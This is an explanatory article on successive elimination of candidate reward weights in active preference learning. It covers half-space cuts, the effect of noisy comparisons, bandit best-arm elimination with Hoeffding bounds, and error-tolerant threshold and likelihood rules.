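# Successive elimination of candidate reward weights in active preference learning

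## What does it mean to rule out a reward with a comparison?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system works out what a person wants from that person's judgements, without anyone writing the goal down as a formula. The judgement is often a comparison, in which the system shows two behaviours and the person says which one is better. Successive elimination of candidate reward weights is one way of using these answers. The system starts with every reward it considers possible, and after each answer it discards the rewards that predicted the opposite answer. This works very well if the person never makes a mistake, but people do, and the simplest version of the method cannot restore a discarded reward.

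Comparisons are popular because people find the alternatives difficult. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people cannot reliably score a robot's performance, and that even experts have trouble demonstrating a movement on a robot with many joints. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of how developers train language models on human judgements, Liu, Shi and Sun similarly note that annotators often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

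### Features and reward weights

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Four things matter: how far the cup stays from a laptop, how far it stays from a person, how high the arm is above the table, and how upright the cup is. A *feature* is a number that measures one of these. Adding up a feature over every moment of the movement gives its value for the whole behaviour. The *reward weights*, written w, set how much each feature counts, and the reward of a behaviour is the weighted sum of its features. The table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, but the simulated person does not care about these, so their weights are zero.

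Weights depend on the person as well as the task. Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people compare simulated drives, with features for staying in lane, speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Most ended up with similar weights, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) argue in *Value Alignment Verification* that modelling what somebody wants as a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it seems, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network. That is right, but no setting of the weights can express a concern that no feature measures. Reward models for language models have the same form. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as a weighted sum over the network's internal representation of a response,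 which is a list of 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice, developers usually train the whole network and not just the weights on top, so the features change during training, and the geometry below is exact only while they stay fixed.

### What one answer removes

A *candidate* is one possible setting of the weights w. The *feature difference* ψ between two behaviours is the features of the first minus those of the second. The first behaviour's reward minus the second's is w·ψ, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of ψ. A person with weights w prefers the first behaviour if w·ψ is positive and the second if it is negative. An answer without error therefore reveals only the sign of w·ψ.

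If both behaviours score the same on some feature, ψ has a zero there and the answer carries no information about that feature's weight. Liu and colleagues note more generally that only differences in reward are identifiable, because adding the same amount to the reward of everything changes no answer. Comparisons also can't reveal the overall scale of the weights, because multiplying w by any positive number leaves the sign of w·ψ, and therefore every answer, unchanged. Only the direction of w matters, which is why Bıyık and Sadigh restrict the search to weight vectors of length at most one.

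The two behaviours tie for candidates with w·ψ = 0. These candidates form a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to ψ, which is a line with two features and a plane with three. An error-free answer shows which side of the boundary contains the true weights. The system keeps that side, called a *half-space*, and discards the other. This removal is called a *cut*. Each further answer gives another half-space, and the true weights must lie in all of them, so the system keeps only their intersection, called the *surviving set*. Because every boundary passes through the origin, the surviving set is a wedge or a many-sided cone with its tip there.

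The surviving set of weights does not always have to shrink to a point before it is useful. In a small map from Brown and colleagues, an agent crosses white ground to reach a green goal and should avoid blue water. The true reward is +50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. Two comparisons, each of which restricts the weights to a half-space, are enough: one between reaching the goal and crossing more white ground, and one between white ground and water. Any weights that satisfy both constraints lead to optimal behaviour on this map, even though the exact values remain open. Brown and colleagues want to examine a finished robot, so here the robot answers the questions, but the geometry is the same. In a driving simulation, one of their tests classified every trial reward correctly with only six of the 100 simulated answers from which they had built it.

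Papers describe the removal of weights in different terms. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes it as removing volume from a hypothesis space, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as cutting that space. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes) uses the term "generalized binary search", and *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses "version space" for the weights that fit the answers so far. "Successive elimination" can also refer to a bandit algorithm that drops inferior options, or to Bıyık and Sadigh's procedure for thinning a list of questions, which doesn't remove any weights.

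### A worked example with two features

We keep only two features of the coffee robot, its distance from the laptop and its distance from the person, and assume that increasing either distance is never bad. Only the direction of w matters, so we can write each candidate as w = (cos φ, sin φ), where φ runs from 0° (only the laptop counts) to 90° (only the person counts). We set the true angle to 30°, which gives w = (0.866, 0.5) and means that this person minds coffee near the laptop more than coffee near herself.

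Every comparison offers her a trade. With ψ = (1, −1), the first path keeps the cup one unit further from the laptop and brings it one unit closer to her. A candidate favours the first path when cos φ − sin φ is positive, that is, when φ is below 45°. At 30° the difference in reward is 0.366, so she picks the first path, and the system discards everything above 45°. It then asks a question that cuts what is left in the middle, at 22.5°, and so on:

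| Answer | Feature difference ψ | Cut at | She prefers | Surviving angles | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 45° | first path | 0° to 45° | 45° |
| 2 | (0.414, −1) | 22.5° | second path | 22.5° to 45° | 22.5° |
| 3 | (0.668, −1) | 33.75° | first path | 22.5° to 33.75° | 11.25° |

The odd-looking numbers are tangents (0.414 is the tangent of 22.5°), and each represents an amount of distance from the laptop. Each question tests whether one unit of distance from the person is worth more or less to her than one of these amounts. The true value for her is tan 30° = 0.577. Three answers have narrowed the range to between 0.414 and 0.668.

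Each answer halves the surviving set, so its width is 90°/2^k after k answers, or 0.7° after seven. No method using yes-or-no answers can guarantee a smaller width, because k such answers can distinguish at most 2^k cases.

The speed comes from the choice of questions. If the cuts fell at random between 0° and 90°, the surviving set around 30° would be about 40° wide on average after three answers and 22° after seven, and narrowing it to an average of one degree would take around 180 questions. Most random questions would eliminate nothing because every surviving candidate predicts the same answer.

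In *active learning*, the system chooses its own questions so as to learn as much as possible from few of them, which is roughly how *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes it. This is useful because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and some pairs are much more informative than others, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes the ideal question as the one that removes as many hypotheses as possible, though its own method lowers the probability of hypotheses without eliminating any.

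The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* also use the two-weight search outside robotics, to learn how someone values the two ways a classifier can be right, such as recognising a disease and recognising its absence. There, too, the two weights are the cosine and sine of one angle, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. With more features, the remaining candidates no longer lie along one line, and finding a question that splits them evenly becomes a separate problem.

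### Answers that are sometimes wrong

So far, we have assumed that every answer is correct. Xie and colleagues note that a real person may make a mistake, misjudge two movements that look alike, or mislead the system on purpose. They call an answer false when it contradicts the ranking implied by the person's own reward. The *error rate*, η, is the probability of a false answer.

The usual model of these errors is the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the probability of preferring one behaviour to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

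P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

The two answers are equally likely when the rewards are equal, and one becomes nearly certain when the rewards are far apart. Liu and colleagues observe that estimating w from such answers is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The error rate in this model is 1 / (1 + exp(|w·ψ|)), so it varies between comparisons and never exceeds one half.

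In the coffee example, the length of w had no effect when the person's answers were error-free, but now it measures how reliable she is. With w = (0.866, 0.5), the first comparison has w·ψ = 0.366 and an error rate of 41%, so her answer is barely better than a guess. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves every cut where it was but lowers the error rate to 2.5%.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that error-free comparisons can never reveal the scale of a reward, whereas comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors do. Recovering the scale requires unlimited data and depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise. It also requires knowing the noise level, because otherwise a strong preference answered carelessly looks the same as a weak one answered carefully. For elimination, it seems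 safest to learn only the direction of w and treat the scale as part of the error model.

Under this model, halving leads to more errors as the cuts approach the true weights, because the comparisons get closer to ties, where people err most. With the weights multiplied by ten, the error rate is 2.5% for the first comparison in the table and 31% for the third, which has w·ψ = 0.79. A system can sometimes reduce the error rate by offering the same trade in larger amounts, which makes ψ longer without moving the cut, but a robot arm over a small table can vary distance only within a limited range.

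### What a single wrong answer does

Suppose the person in the example answers the first comparison wrongly and every later one correctly. At 45° she says "second path", so the system keeps 45° to 90° and discards the true angle of 30°. It next cuts at 67.5°, with ψ = (2.414, −1). She correctly prefers the first path, which leaves 45° to 67.5°. Her correct answer to the next cut, at 56.25°, leaves 45° to 56.25°. Each correct answer moves the estimate closer to 45°, but none can move it below 45°. After ten answers, the surviving set is less than a tenth of a degree wide and 15° from the true angle.

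The error can make the robot choose a path the person would not. With ψ = (0.8, −1), the first path has 0.8 more of the first feature than the second path and 1 less of the second feature. The person would take the first path, because 0.577 more of the first feature is enough to make up for that loss. A robot with weights at 45° requires 1 more, so it takes the second path.

Worse, the mistake cannot be detected from the record. Every question had surviving candidates on both sides, so either answer left some of them, and the surviving set could not become empty. If the system had asked the three questions in the table regardless of the answers, it would have detected the error, because the correct answer to the third, "below 33.75°", contradicts every candidate between 45° and 90°. The surviving set would then have been empty, showing that some answer was wrong, though not which one. Asking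 only where the survivors disagree saves questions by skipping those with a predictable answer, but those are the questions that could have exposed the error. The only sign of it is that all the later answers point the same way, and a true angle just above 45° would produce that pattern too.

The earlier a wrong answer comes, the further off the system can end up. If the first k − 1 answers are right and answer k is wrong, the truth lies at most 90°/2^k outside the new surviving set. This limit is 45° for an error on the first question and less than 1° for an error on the seventh.

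Xie and colleagues prove the corresponding pair of results for rewards of any form, including neural networks. If the true reward is among the initial candidates and all answers are true, it survives every cut. A single false answer removes it permanently, because the surviving set can only shrink. Plain elimination is therefore brittle even when the error rate is low. At a constant error rate η of 10%, the true reward survives seven answers with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%, and twenty answers with probability 12%.

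A system has to discard candidates to narrow the set, but if it discards each one at its first contradiction, it will thus probably discard the true one before long. Any workable rule must specify how much evidence against a candidate is needed before the system may drop it, and how many extra questions this caution requires.

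## How does successive elimination work in the bandit problem it comes from?

The *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a simpler problem with good answers to how much evidence a rule needs before it drops an option, and how much is lost by waiting for that evidence. A learner chooses among several arms that pay out at random. It can try each arm as often as it likes, but it isn't told which one pays best on average. In this section the arms are options such as treatments in a clinical trial, until the last part, where they become candidate rewards.

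### The best-arm problem

There are n arms. Each *sample* of arm i gives a payoff between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean p_i. Bandit papers call the payoff a reward, but the learner sees it directly, whereas a person's reward has to be inferred from her answers. We number the arms from best to worst, so p_1 is the highest mean, and write Δ_i = p_1 − p_i for the *gap* between the best arm and arm i. The learner must identify the best arm in as few samples as possible, and the total payoff along the way doesn't matter. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, trace the problem to the 1950s.

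The problem has two versions. With *fixed confidence*, the learner is given an allowed failure probability δ and samples until it can name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Successive elimination is an algorithm for this version. With a *fixed budget*, the learner is given a set number of samples and makes the best choice it can, as when a system's user will answer only twenty questions. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the fixed-budget version is no harder, up to logarithmic factors. Its procedure splits the budget into stages and runs a fixed-confidence algorithm in each, starting with a very small δ and increasing it until a run finishes in time.

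### The algorithm

The standard version comes from Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. It needs to know n and δ but none of the gaps. All arms survive at the start, and round t goes as follows:

1. Sample every surviving arm once and update its average. Each survivor now has t samples.
2. Compute the *confidence radius* α_t = √(ln(cnt²/δ)/t), where c is a constant greater than 4.
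3. Find the highest average among the survivors, and discard every arm whose average trails it by at least 2α_t.
4. If one arm remains, stop and output it. Otherwise, start round t + 1.

The paper's pseudocode runs the loop "until |S| > 1", where S is the surviving set. This condition would end the loop after the first round. The intended condition is |S| = 1, as in the lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* (Agnew and Kaftan, 2018).

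The radius α_t is the margin of error on either side of each arm's average. The algorithm eliminates an arm once the top of its interval is at or below the bottom of the leader's. Since t grows much faster than its logarithm, the intervals shrink towards zero, and those of any two arms with different means eventually stop overlapping.

### Why the best arm survives

The proof rests on *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average can stray from its mean. For t independent samples between 0 and 1,

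P(|average − mean| ≥ α) ≤ 2·exp(−2α²t)

After 100 samples, for instance, the probability of an error of 0.2 or more is at most 0.07%, while the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 27%. Substituting α_t for the error in the formula gives a probability of at most 2δ/(cnt²) that a given arm's average is off by α_t or more in a given round.

The algorithm relies on many averages over many rounds, and any of them could be misleading. The proof therefore uses the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is less than 2, so the probability that a given arm's average ever strays that far is below 4δ/(cn), which is less than δ/n because c exceeds 4. Summing over the n arms, the probability that any arm's average ever strays that far is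 less than δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average stays within α_t of its mean in every round. When this holds, the best arm's average is at least p_1 − α_t and arm i's average is at most p_i + α_t, so arm i can lead the best arm by at most 2α_t − Δ_i. This is less than the 2α_t lead needed to discard the best arm, so the best arm is never discarded. By the same bounds, the best arm leads arm i by at least Δ_i − 2α_t, so arm i is discarded by the time α_t falls to Δ_i/4.

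Unlike plain elimination, successive elimination therefore tolerates any number of bad samples as long as chance could plausibly have produced them.

The radius includes t² because the algorithm checks the arms after every round. Agnew and Kaftan compare this with A/B testing, where a company shows two versions of a website to different visitors. If the company applies an ordinary significance test after each visitor and stops at the first positive result, it will eventually report a difference between identical versions. A radius that holds in all rounds simultaneously prevents this, but it has to be wider. Newer bounds reduce the extra width by letting the round number enter only through the logarithm of its logarithm. Checking less often also reduces it. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a phased version that halves the permitted error from one phase to the next and discards arms only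 at the end of a phase, so the union bound has to cover a few phases instead of thousands of rounds.

### How many samples it takes

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of samples is at most of the order of

Σ ln(n/(δΔ_i)) / Δ_i²

where the sum runs over all arms except the best. The square comes from the radius, which shrinks roughly like 1/√t: to detect a gap half as large, the learner needs four times as many samples, and slightly more because of the logarithm. Arms with large gaps leave early and stop costing anything, and most of the work goes into telling the best arm from its closest rivals.

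Suppose three arms have means 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and their observed averages happen to equal these means. With c = 5 and δ = 0.05, α_t = √(ln(300t²)/t).

| Round | Radius α_t | Lead needed to discard | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 4.78 | nothing, since no lead can exceed 1 |
| 55 | 0.499 | 0.999 | discarding becomes possible at all |
| 271 | 0.250 | 0.500 | the third arm leaves (gap 0.5) |
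| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.279 | nothing |
| 2,101 | 0.100 | 0.200 | the second arm leaves (gap 0.2) |

The learner samples the third arm 271 times and the other two 2,101 times each, for a total of about 4,470 samples. Sampling all three until the end would take about 6,300. The second arm's gap is 2.5 times smaller than the third's, and the second arm takes 7.8 times as many samples to eliminate, somewhat more than the 6.25 times expected from the squared gap ratio alone.

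In the worst case, where every average is as misleading as the radius allows, the third arm could stay until round 1,281 and the second until about round 9,620, for a total of roughly 20,500 samples. But the radius is wider than necessary, because the proof drops a factor of two in Hoeffding's exponent. Agnew and Kaftan keep that factor, and their radius, √(ln(4nt²/δ)/(2t)), reduces the total in the example from 4,470 to about 2,040 with the same guarantee.

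The logarithm in the bound leaves some room for improvement. Jamieson and Nowak compare the bound with a lower limit from 2004, which is the sum of 1/Δ_i² alone, and list later algorithms that come closer to that limit. In their simulation with six arms, whose means fall from 1 to 0 in equal steps, successive elimination "peels one arm away at a time", and for a long while the number of times it has sampled each arm gives little indication of which is best. Methods that always sample the arm with the highest plausible mean concentrate on the best arm much sooner, although the proven bounds on their total number of samples are similar.

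Even-Dar and colleagues also tried elimination in reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation the learner faces next. In randomly generated problems with 20 situations and 50 actions, discarding inferior actions reduced the samples needed for a given precision by 40% to 50% compared with a standard algorithm. Elimination also did well on a simulated network queue, but there they started with narrower intervals than the theory prescribes and forbade elimination during an initial period, so the proof does not cover that version.

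### When the best arm is lost

The guarantee leaves a probability of up to δ that some average strays too far from its true mean, in which case the algorithm may permanently discard the best arm. Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing the Loose Brake*, simulated 1,000 runs with means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 and δ = 0.01, and stopped any run that was unfinished after 30,000 steps. In every stopped run, the algorithm had already discarded the best arm. The two remaining arms had equal means, so many of these runs would probably never have ended. They also prove that successive elimination can run forever with positive probability. Their lower bound on that probability, of order δ^118, is extremely small, but they attribute this to a loose analysis, and the share of unfinished runs in their simulations was much larger.

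A long run can therefore mean either that the leading arms are nearly equal or that the best arm has been eliminated. The samples from the remaining arms do not show which of these is true.

Even-Dar and colleagues suggest a modification that ends such runs. The learner accepts an *ε-optimal* arm, one whose mean is within ε of the best, and stops once each of the k surviving arms has been sampled on the order of ln(k/δ)/ε² times. This is reasonable whenever a small loss is acceptable, but it cannot restore an arm that has already been eliminated.

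### The naive algorithm and median elimination

A learner that accepts an ε-optimal arm can use the naive algorithm, which eliminates nothing. It samples every arm (4/ε²)·ln(2n/δ) times and picks the one with the highest average, which takes on the order of (n/ε²)·ln(n/δ) samples in total. In the three-arm example, with ε just below 0.2, it needs 479 samples per arm, or about 1,440 in total, a third of what successive elimination used.

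That choice of ε requires knowing that no rival is closer than 0.2 to the best arm. A learner without that knowledge has to choose ε cautiously, and with ε = 0.01 the naive algorithm takes about 575,000 samples on the same three arms. Successive elimination needs no such guess, because it uses the data to decide when to stop sampling each arm. This seems to be its main advantage, more than the drop from 6,300 samples to 4,470.

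*Median elimination*, from the same paper, removes the ln n from the naive bound and needs on the order of (n/ε²)·ln(1/δ) samples. In each phase it samples the surviving arms equally and discards those below the median. The best arm may be discarded, but the method limits how far the best mean among the survivors can fall. The limit is ε/4 in the first phase and shrinks by a quarter in each later phase, so the total loss is at most ε. The number of samples per arm rises by a factor of about 16/9 from phase to phase while the number of arms halves, so each phase uses roughly 8/9 as many samples as the one before and the total stays proportional to n.

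Median elimination has the best order of growth of the three when there are many arms, but its constants are very large. Its first phase would take 7,660 samples per arm in our example, sixteen times what the naive algorithm needs to finish. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, calculate that the naive algorithm needs fewer samples whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 arms. They replace median elimination with a method that needs at most 18·(n/ε²)·ln(1/δ) samples when δ is below 0.05, an improvement by a factor of more than 300. Jamieson and Nowak saw the same problem in simulations, where an algorithm with the best known bound, which uses median elimination as a component, barely beat sampling all arms equally. Order of growth is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a person would have to answer.

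### When the arms are candidate rewards

In Maron and Moore's *Hoeffding Races*, the arms are candidate prediction models, and the goal is to find the one with the lowest error on a set of test points. The procedure repeatedly draws a test point at random, scores every surviving model on it, and discards any model whose lowest plausible error exceeds the highest plausible error of the best one. In a robot-control task with 95 models and 972 points, it made 15,637 predictions, compared with 92,340 for an exhaustive comparison, and ended with six models. In a pool-table task where many models did about equally well, it made only a tenth fewer predictions than an exhaustive comparison, and 75 of the 95 models were left.

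Candidate reward weights fit into this scheme, with a comparison in place of the test point. A candidate's payoff is 1 if it predicts the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't, so its mean payoff is the share of answers it would predict in the long run. Each answer therefore scores every candidate. These scores depend on each other, but the union bound doesn't require independence, so the proof still holds as long as the system draws its comparisons at random.

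Unlike discarding an arm in a bandit, which saves all the samples that arm would have received, discarding a candidate directly saves only computation, because answering a comparison takes the person the same effort however many candidates it scores. Elimination can reduce the number of questions only indirectly, by showing which comparisons are still worth asking. But a system that uses elimination this way no longer satisfies the conditions of the proof above, which assumes that all samples of an arm come from the same distribution.

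A comparison also can't separate candidates that predict the same answer, so discarding a wrong candidate can take a very large number of comparisons. Suppose the coffee robot has one candidate at every whole degree from 0° to 90°, 91 in all, the true angle is again 30°, and the comparisons cut at random. The candidates at 30° and 31° then disagree on one comparison in 90, so their gap is 1/90 even if the person never makes a mistake. With c = 5 and δ = 0.05, the elimination rule needs about 1.2 million random comparisons to discard the candidate at 31°. If every comparison cut between the two, the gap would be 1 and the rule would need 71 comparisons. Choosing better comparisons therefore reduces the number needed here far more than any refinement of the radius would.

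Those 91 candidates were a simplification, since real weights vary continuously. With infinitely many arms, ln(cnt²/δ) is infinite and the rule never discards anything. A grid makes the number of candidates finite, and even a large grid needs fairly few extra answers, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ten values for each of four weights make 10,000 candidates, whose logarithm is 9.2. Twenty weights make 10^20 candidates, whose logarithm is only 46, but no computer could score that many one by one. A finer grid also puts more candidates close to the true weights, and these are harder to rule out because their gaps are smaller. The true weights may still lie between grid points, so a realistic goal is to find a candidate close enough to them, as with an ε-optimal arm. Treating the candidates as unrelated arms also wastes information, because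 candidates with similar weights predict mostly the same answers. Methods for *linear bandits*, where an arm's mean is a weighted sum of its known features, use such similarities to learn about many arms from a sample of one.

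## How can candidates be eliminated safely when some answers are wrong?

If a single contradicting answer eliminates a candidate and 10% of answers are wrong, the true weights have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty informative answers. For a 95% chance, the person could make at most about one mistake in 390 answers. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes a related problem in practice. Many active learners do well with a few labelled examples, but as the number grows they often do worse than learners that pick examples at random. Castro and Nowak take this as a sign that the first few examples often mislead the learner.

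Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of eliminating the true weights. With three repeats and independent errors, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the true weights survive twenty questions with probability 57%. Raising that probability above 95% takes nine repeats of each question, or 180 answers. Many of these are wasted, because once five answers agree, any remaining answers can't change the majority. Stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead of the other takes fewer answers. Waiting for a lead of three takes about 3.7 answers per question, or 75 in total, and the true weights survive with probability 97%.

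### A threshold on the lead

The same idea works for any set of N candidates, even if the system never repeats a question. Suppose the true weights are among the candidates and each answer is false with probability η < 1/2, regardless of earlier answers. A candidate makes an error when its prediction differs from the person's answer. The system discards a candidate as soon as some rival has made at least τ fewer errors on the questions where their predictions differ. On all other questions, either both make an error or neither does, so the difference in their total error counts is the same. The system therefore needs only one error count per candidate, and it discards any candidate whose count exceeds the lowest by at least τ.

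To see why this is safe, compare the true candidate with one rival. Let the lead L be the rival's errors minus the true candidate's errors. It starts at zero. Each time the two disagree, it rises by one with probability 1 − η and falls by one with probability η. This is a random walk with an upward drift, and the rival can eliminate the true candidate only if L falls to −τ. The probability that this ever happens, over any number of questions, is limited:

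P(L ever reaches −τ) ≤ (η/(1 − η))^τ

The proof is short. Write r = η/(1 − η), which is less than 1, and follow the quantity M = r^L. It starts at 1. When L rises, M is multiplied by r, and when L falls, M is divided by r, so the expected factor is

(1 − η)·r + η/r = η + (1 − η) = 1

The expected value of M therefore stays at 1. If L reaches −τ, M has grown to r^(−τ). Because M is never negative and its expected value is 1, the probability that it reaches r^(−τ) is at most r^τ, which is the bound.

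This argument holds however the system chooses its questions, even if it uses all the earlier answers. Once the system has chosen a question, either the two candidates agree and L does not change, or they disagree and the next answer is false with probability η as before. The bandit proof of Even-Dar and colleagues does not allow this flexibility, because it requires all samples of an arm to come from one distribution. The bound also holds if the error rate varies between questions but never exceeds η, because the expected factor is then at most 1.

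There are N − 1 rivals, so by the union bound the probability of losing the true candidate is at most (N − 1)·r^τ. To keep this below δ, we need

τ ≥ ln((N − 1)/δ) / ln((1 − η)/η)

The lead over a rival grows by 1 − 2η per disagreement on average, so discarding that rival takes an expected τ/(1 − 2η) disagreements at most. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Error rate η | Threshold τ | Expected disagreements per rival | Bound on losing the true candidate |
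|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 6 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 9 | 22.5 | 4.8% |
| 40% | 19 | 95 | 4.5% |

The threshold depends much less on the number of candidates than on the error rate. At a 10% error rate, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the threshold only from 4 to 6. The threshold rule also needs far fewer comparisons than the bandit rule, which needed 71 error-free comparisons between 30° and 31° to discard the coffee robot's candidate at 31°. When set for a 10% error rate, the threshold rule needs only four. It needs fewer because it uses a known limit on the error rate, which the bandit rule does not require.

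That limit on the error rate matters, and it seems safer to set it too high than too low. If the designer assumes 40% and the person errs only 10% of the time, discarding a rival takes about 24 disagreements instead of 5. If the designer assumes 10% and the person errs 40% of the time, the true candidate has a (2/3)^4, or 20%, chance of being eliminated by a single rival that keeps disagreeing with it, instead of the 0.015% the designer expected.

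Each answer counts against many candidates, so the total number of questions is much smaller than a reader might infer from the last columns. For example, the system can start with the 91 candidates at whole degrees from 0° to 90° and halve the surviving set as before, but repeat each question until one answer leads by four. Seven halvings are enough, so the search takes about 35 answers at an error rate of 10%. If the person never erred, the system could ask each question once and would need only seven answers.

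Even this is more cautious than necessary. The union bound adds up 90 risks, one for each rival, but in this search all the candidates on one side of a cut make the same predictions, so the true candidate is at risk only seven times. A lead of three then keeps the probability of eliminating it below 1%, and the search takes about 26 answers.

A published bound gives similar numbers. Castro and Nowak report it for an algorithm by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which also searches for a threshold with noisy answers but reweights the possible positions instead of discarding them. Divide the range into intervals that each cover a fraction t of it, and let c = ½ − η. After n answers,

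P(true threshold lies outside the chosen interval) ≤ (1/t)·(½ + ½√(1 − 4c²))^n

With 90 intervals and an error rate of 10%, the bound after n answers is 90 × 0.8^n, which falls below 5% at n = 34. Halving the width of the intervals adds about three answers, compared with one for error-free bisection. So for a fixed error rate below one half, the number of questions still grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the desired precision.

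### From a list of candidates to continuous weights

For continuous weights, the candidates can again be the points of a grid. A *covering argument* uses a grid fine enough that every possible w is within distance ε of a grid point. With d weights, the grid needs on the order of (1/ε)^d points, so ln N is roughly d·ln(1/ε). For a vector of four weights with length at most one and ε = 0.01, a standard estimate gives at most 201^4, or about 1.6 billion, points. At a 10% error rate and δ = 0.05, this raises the threshold to 12.

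However, the proof applies only to the true weights, not to the nearest grid point, which stands in for them. The grid point mispredicts the correct answer to every comparison whose boundary passes between it and the true weights, and its error rate on those comparisons is 90%. If they make up a random tenth of the comparisons that separate the grid point from a rival, its error rate across that set rises from 10% to 18%, which a higher threshold can offset. If they make up more than half, the random walk drifts downwards and the system will eventually discard the grid point. Randomly chosen comparisons are rarely of this kind, but a system that is closing in on the true weights will eventually use mostly such comparisons. The covering argument therefore works only if the system stops refining its cuts before they become as fine as the grid.

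A fixed pool of comparisons avoids this difficulty. If two weight vectors predict the same answer to every comparison in the pool, no answer can distinguish them, so the system can treat them as one candidate and count patterns of predictions instead of grid points. There are surprisingly few patterns. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which bounds the logarithm of this number by a term of order d·ln(n/d) for a pool of n examples. Here d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of predictors is. For a weighted sum of features, it equals the number of weights.

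For four weights and 1,000 comparisons, the exact maximum is about 332 million answer patterns, which gives a threshold of 11 at a 10% error rate. The true weights always produce one of these patterns, so the proof applies without another candidate standing in for them. Scoring so many candidates still takes a lot of computation.

### Likelihood instead of error counts

Counting errors treats all contradictions equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that contradicts a candidate is weak evidence against it if the candidate implies a near-tie, and strong evidence if it implies a clear preference. *Log-loss* accounts for this by adding −ln p to a candidate's score for each answer, where p is the answer's probability under that candidate. A *likelihood-based confidence set* contains every candidate whose total log-loss is within a margin β of the lowest.

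The earlier proof works almost unchanged if M is replaced by the probability that a rival assigns to all the answers so far, divided by the probability that the true candidate assigns to them. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 regardless of the next question, because the rival's probabilities for the two possible answers sum to 1. For N candidates, β = ln((N − 1)/δ) is therefore enough, which is 7.6 with 100 candidates and δ = 0.05. When the error rate is the same for every question, each disagreement changes the difference in log-loss by ln((1 − η)/η), and discarding candidates that leave the set is equivalent to the threshold rule.

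Suppose the woman with the coffee robot has the earlier weights multiplied by five, and she answers the first comparison, ψ = (1, −1), wrongly. The true candidate, at 30°, gave this answer a probability of 14%, while a candidate at 60° gave it 86%. The true candidate's log-loss is therefore 1.83 higher than the other's. This is well within the margin of 7.6, so the true candidate stays. Wrong answers to this comparison would have to outnumber right ones by five before it was eliminated.

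*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves a corresponding result for any class of bounded reward functions, linear or not, under the Bradley–Terry model. Its β grows with the logarithm of the number of functions or, if there are infinitely many, with the logarithm of the number needed to cover them at a given precision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies in every confidence set, so a system can permanently discard any candidate that falls outside one of them.

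The constants in this general result are large. For 100 functions with rewards between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a β of about 1,730 after 100 answers, compared with 7.6 from the simple argument for a finite list. One answer can change the difference between two log-losses by at most 2, so no candidate could be eliminated before roughly 890 answers. The formula shows how β has to grow with the size of the class, but a system that used it literally would eliminate almost nothing in a session of realistic length. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that active learning practitioners usually replace the logarithmic term in bounds like this with a constant that they tune, and that this constant is hard to choose before seeing a lot of data. The proof no longer applies when the term is replaced this way.

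### Elimination without a model of the errors

The threshold rule needs a limit on the error rate of each question, and the likelihood set needs the right formula for the errors. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) presents an algorithm, A², that needs neither. "Agnostic" means that no candidate has to be perfect and that the errors can come from anywhere, including an adversary. A² assumes only that the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The paper's classifiers correspond to candidate rewards, which sort comparisons by the sign of w·ψ, and its labels correspond to the person's answers.

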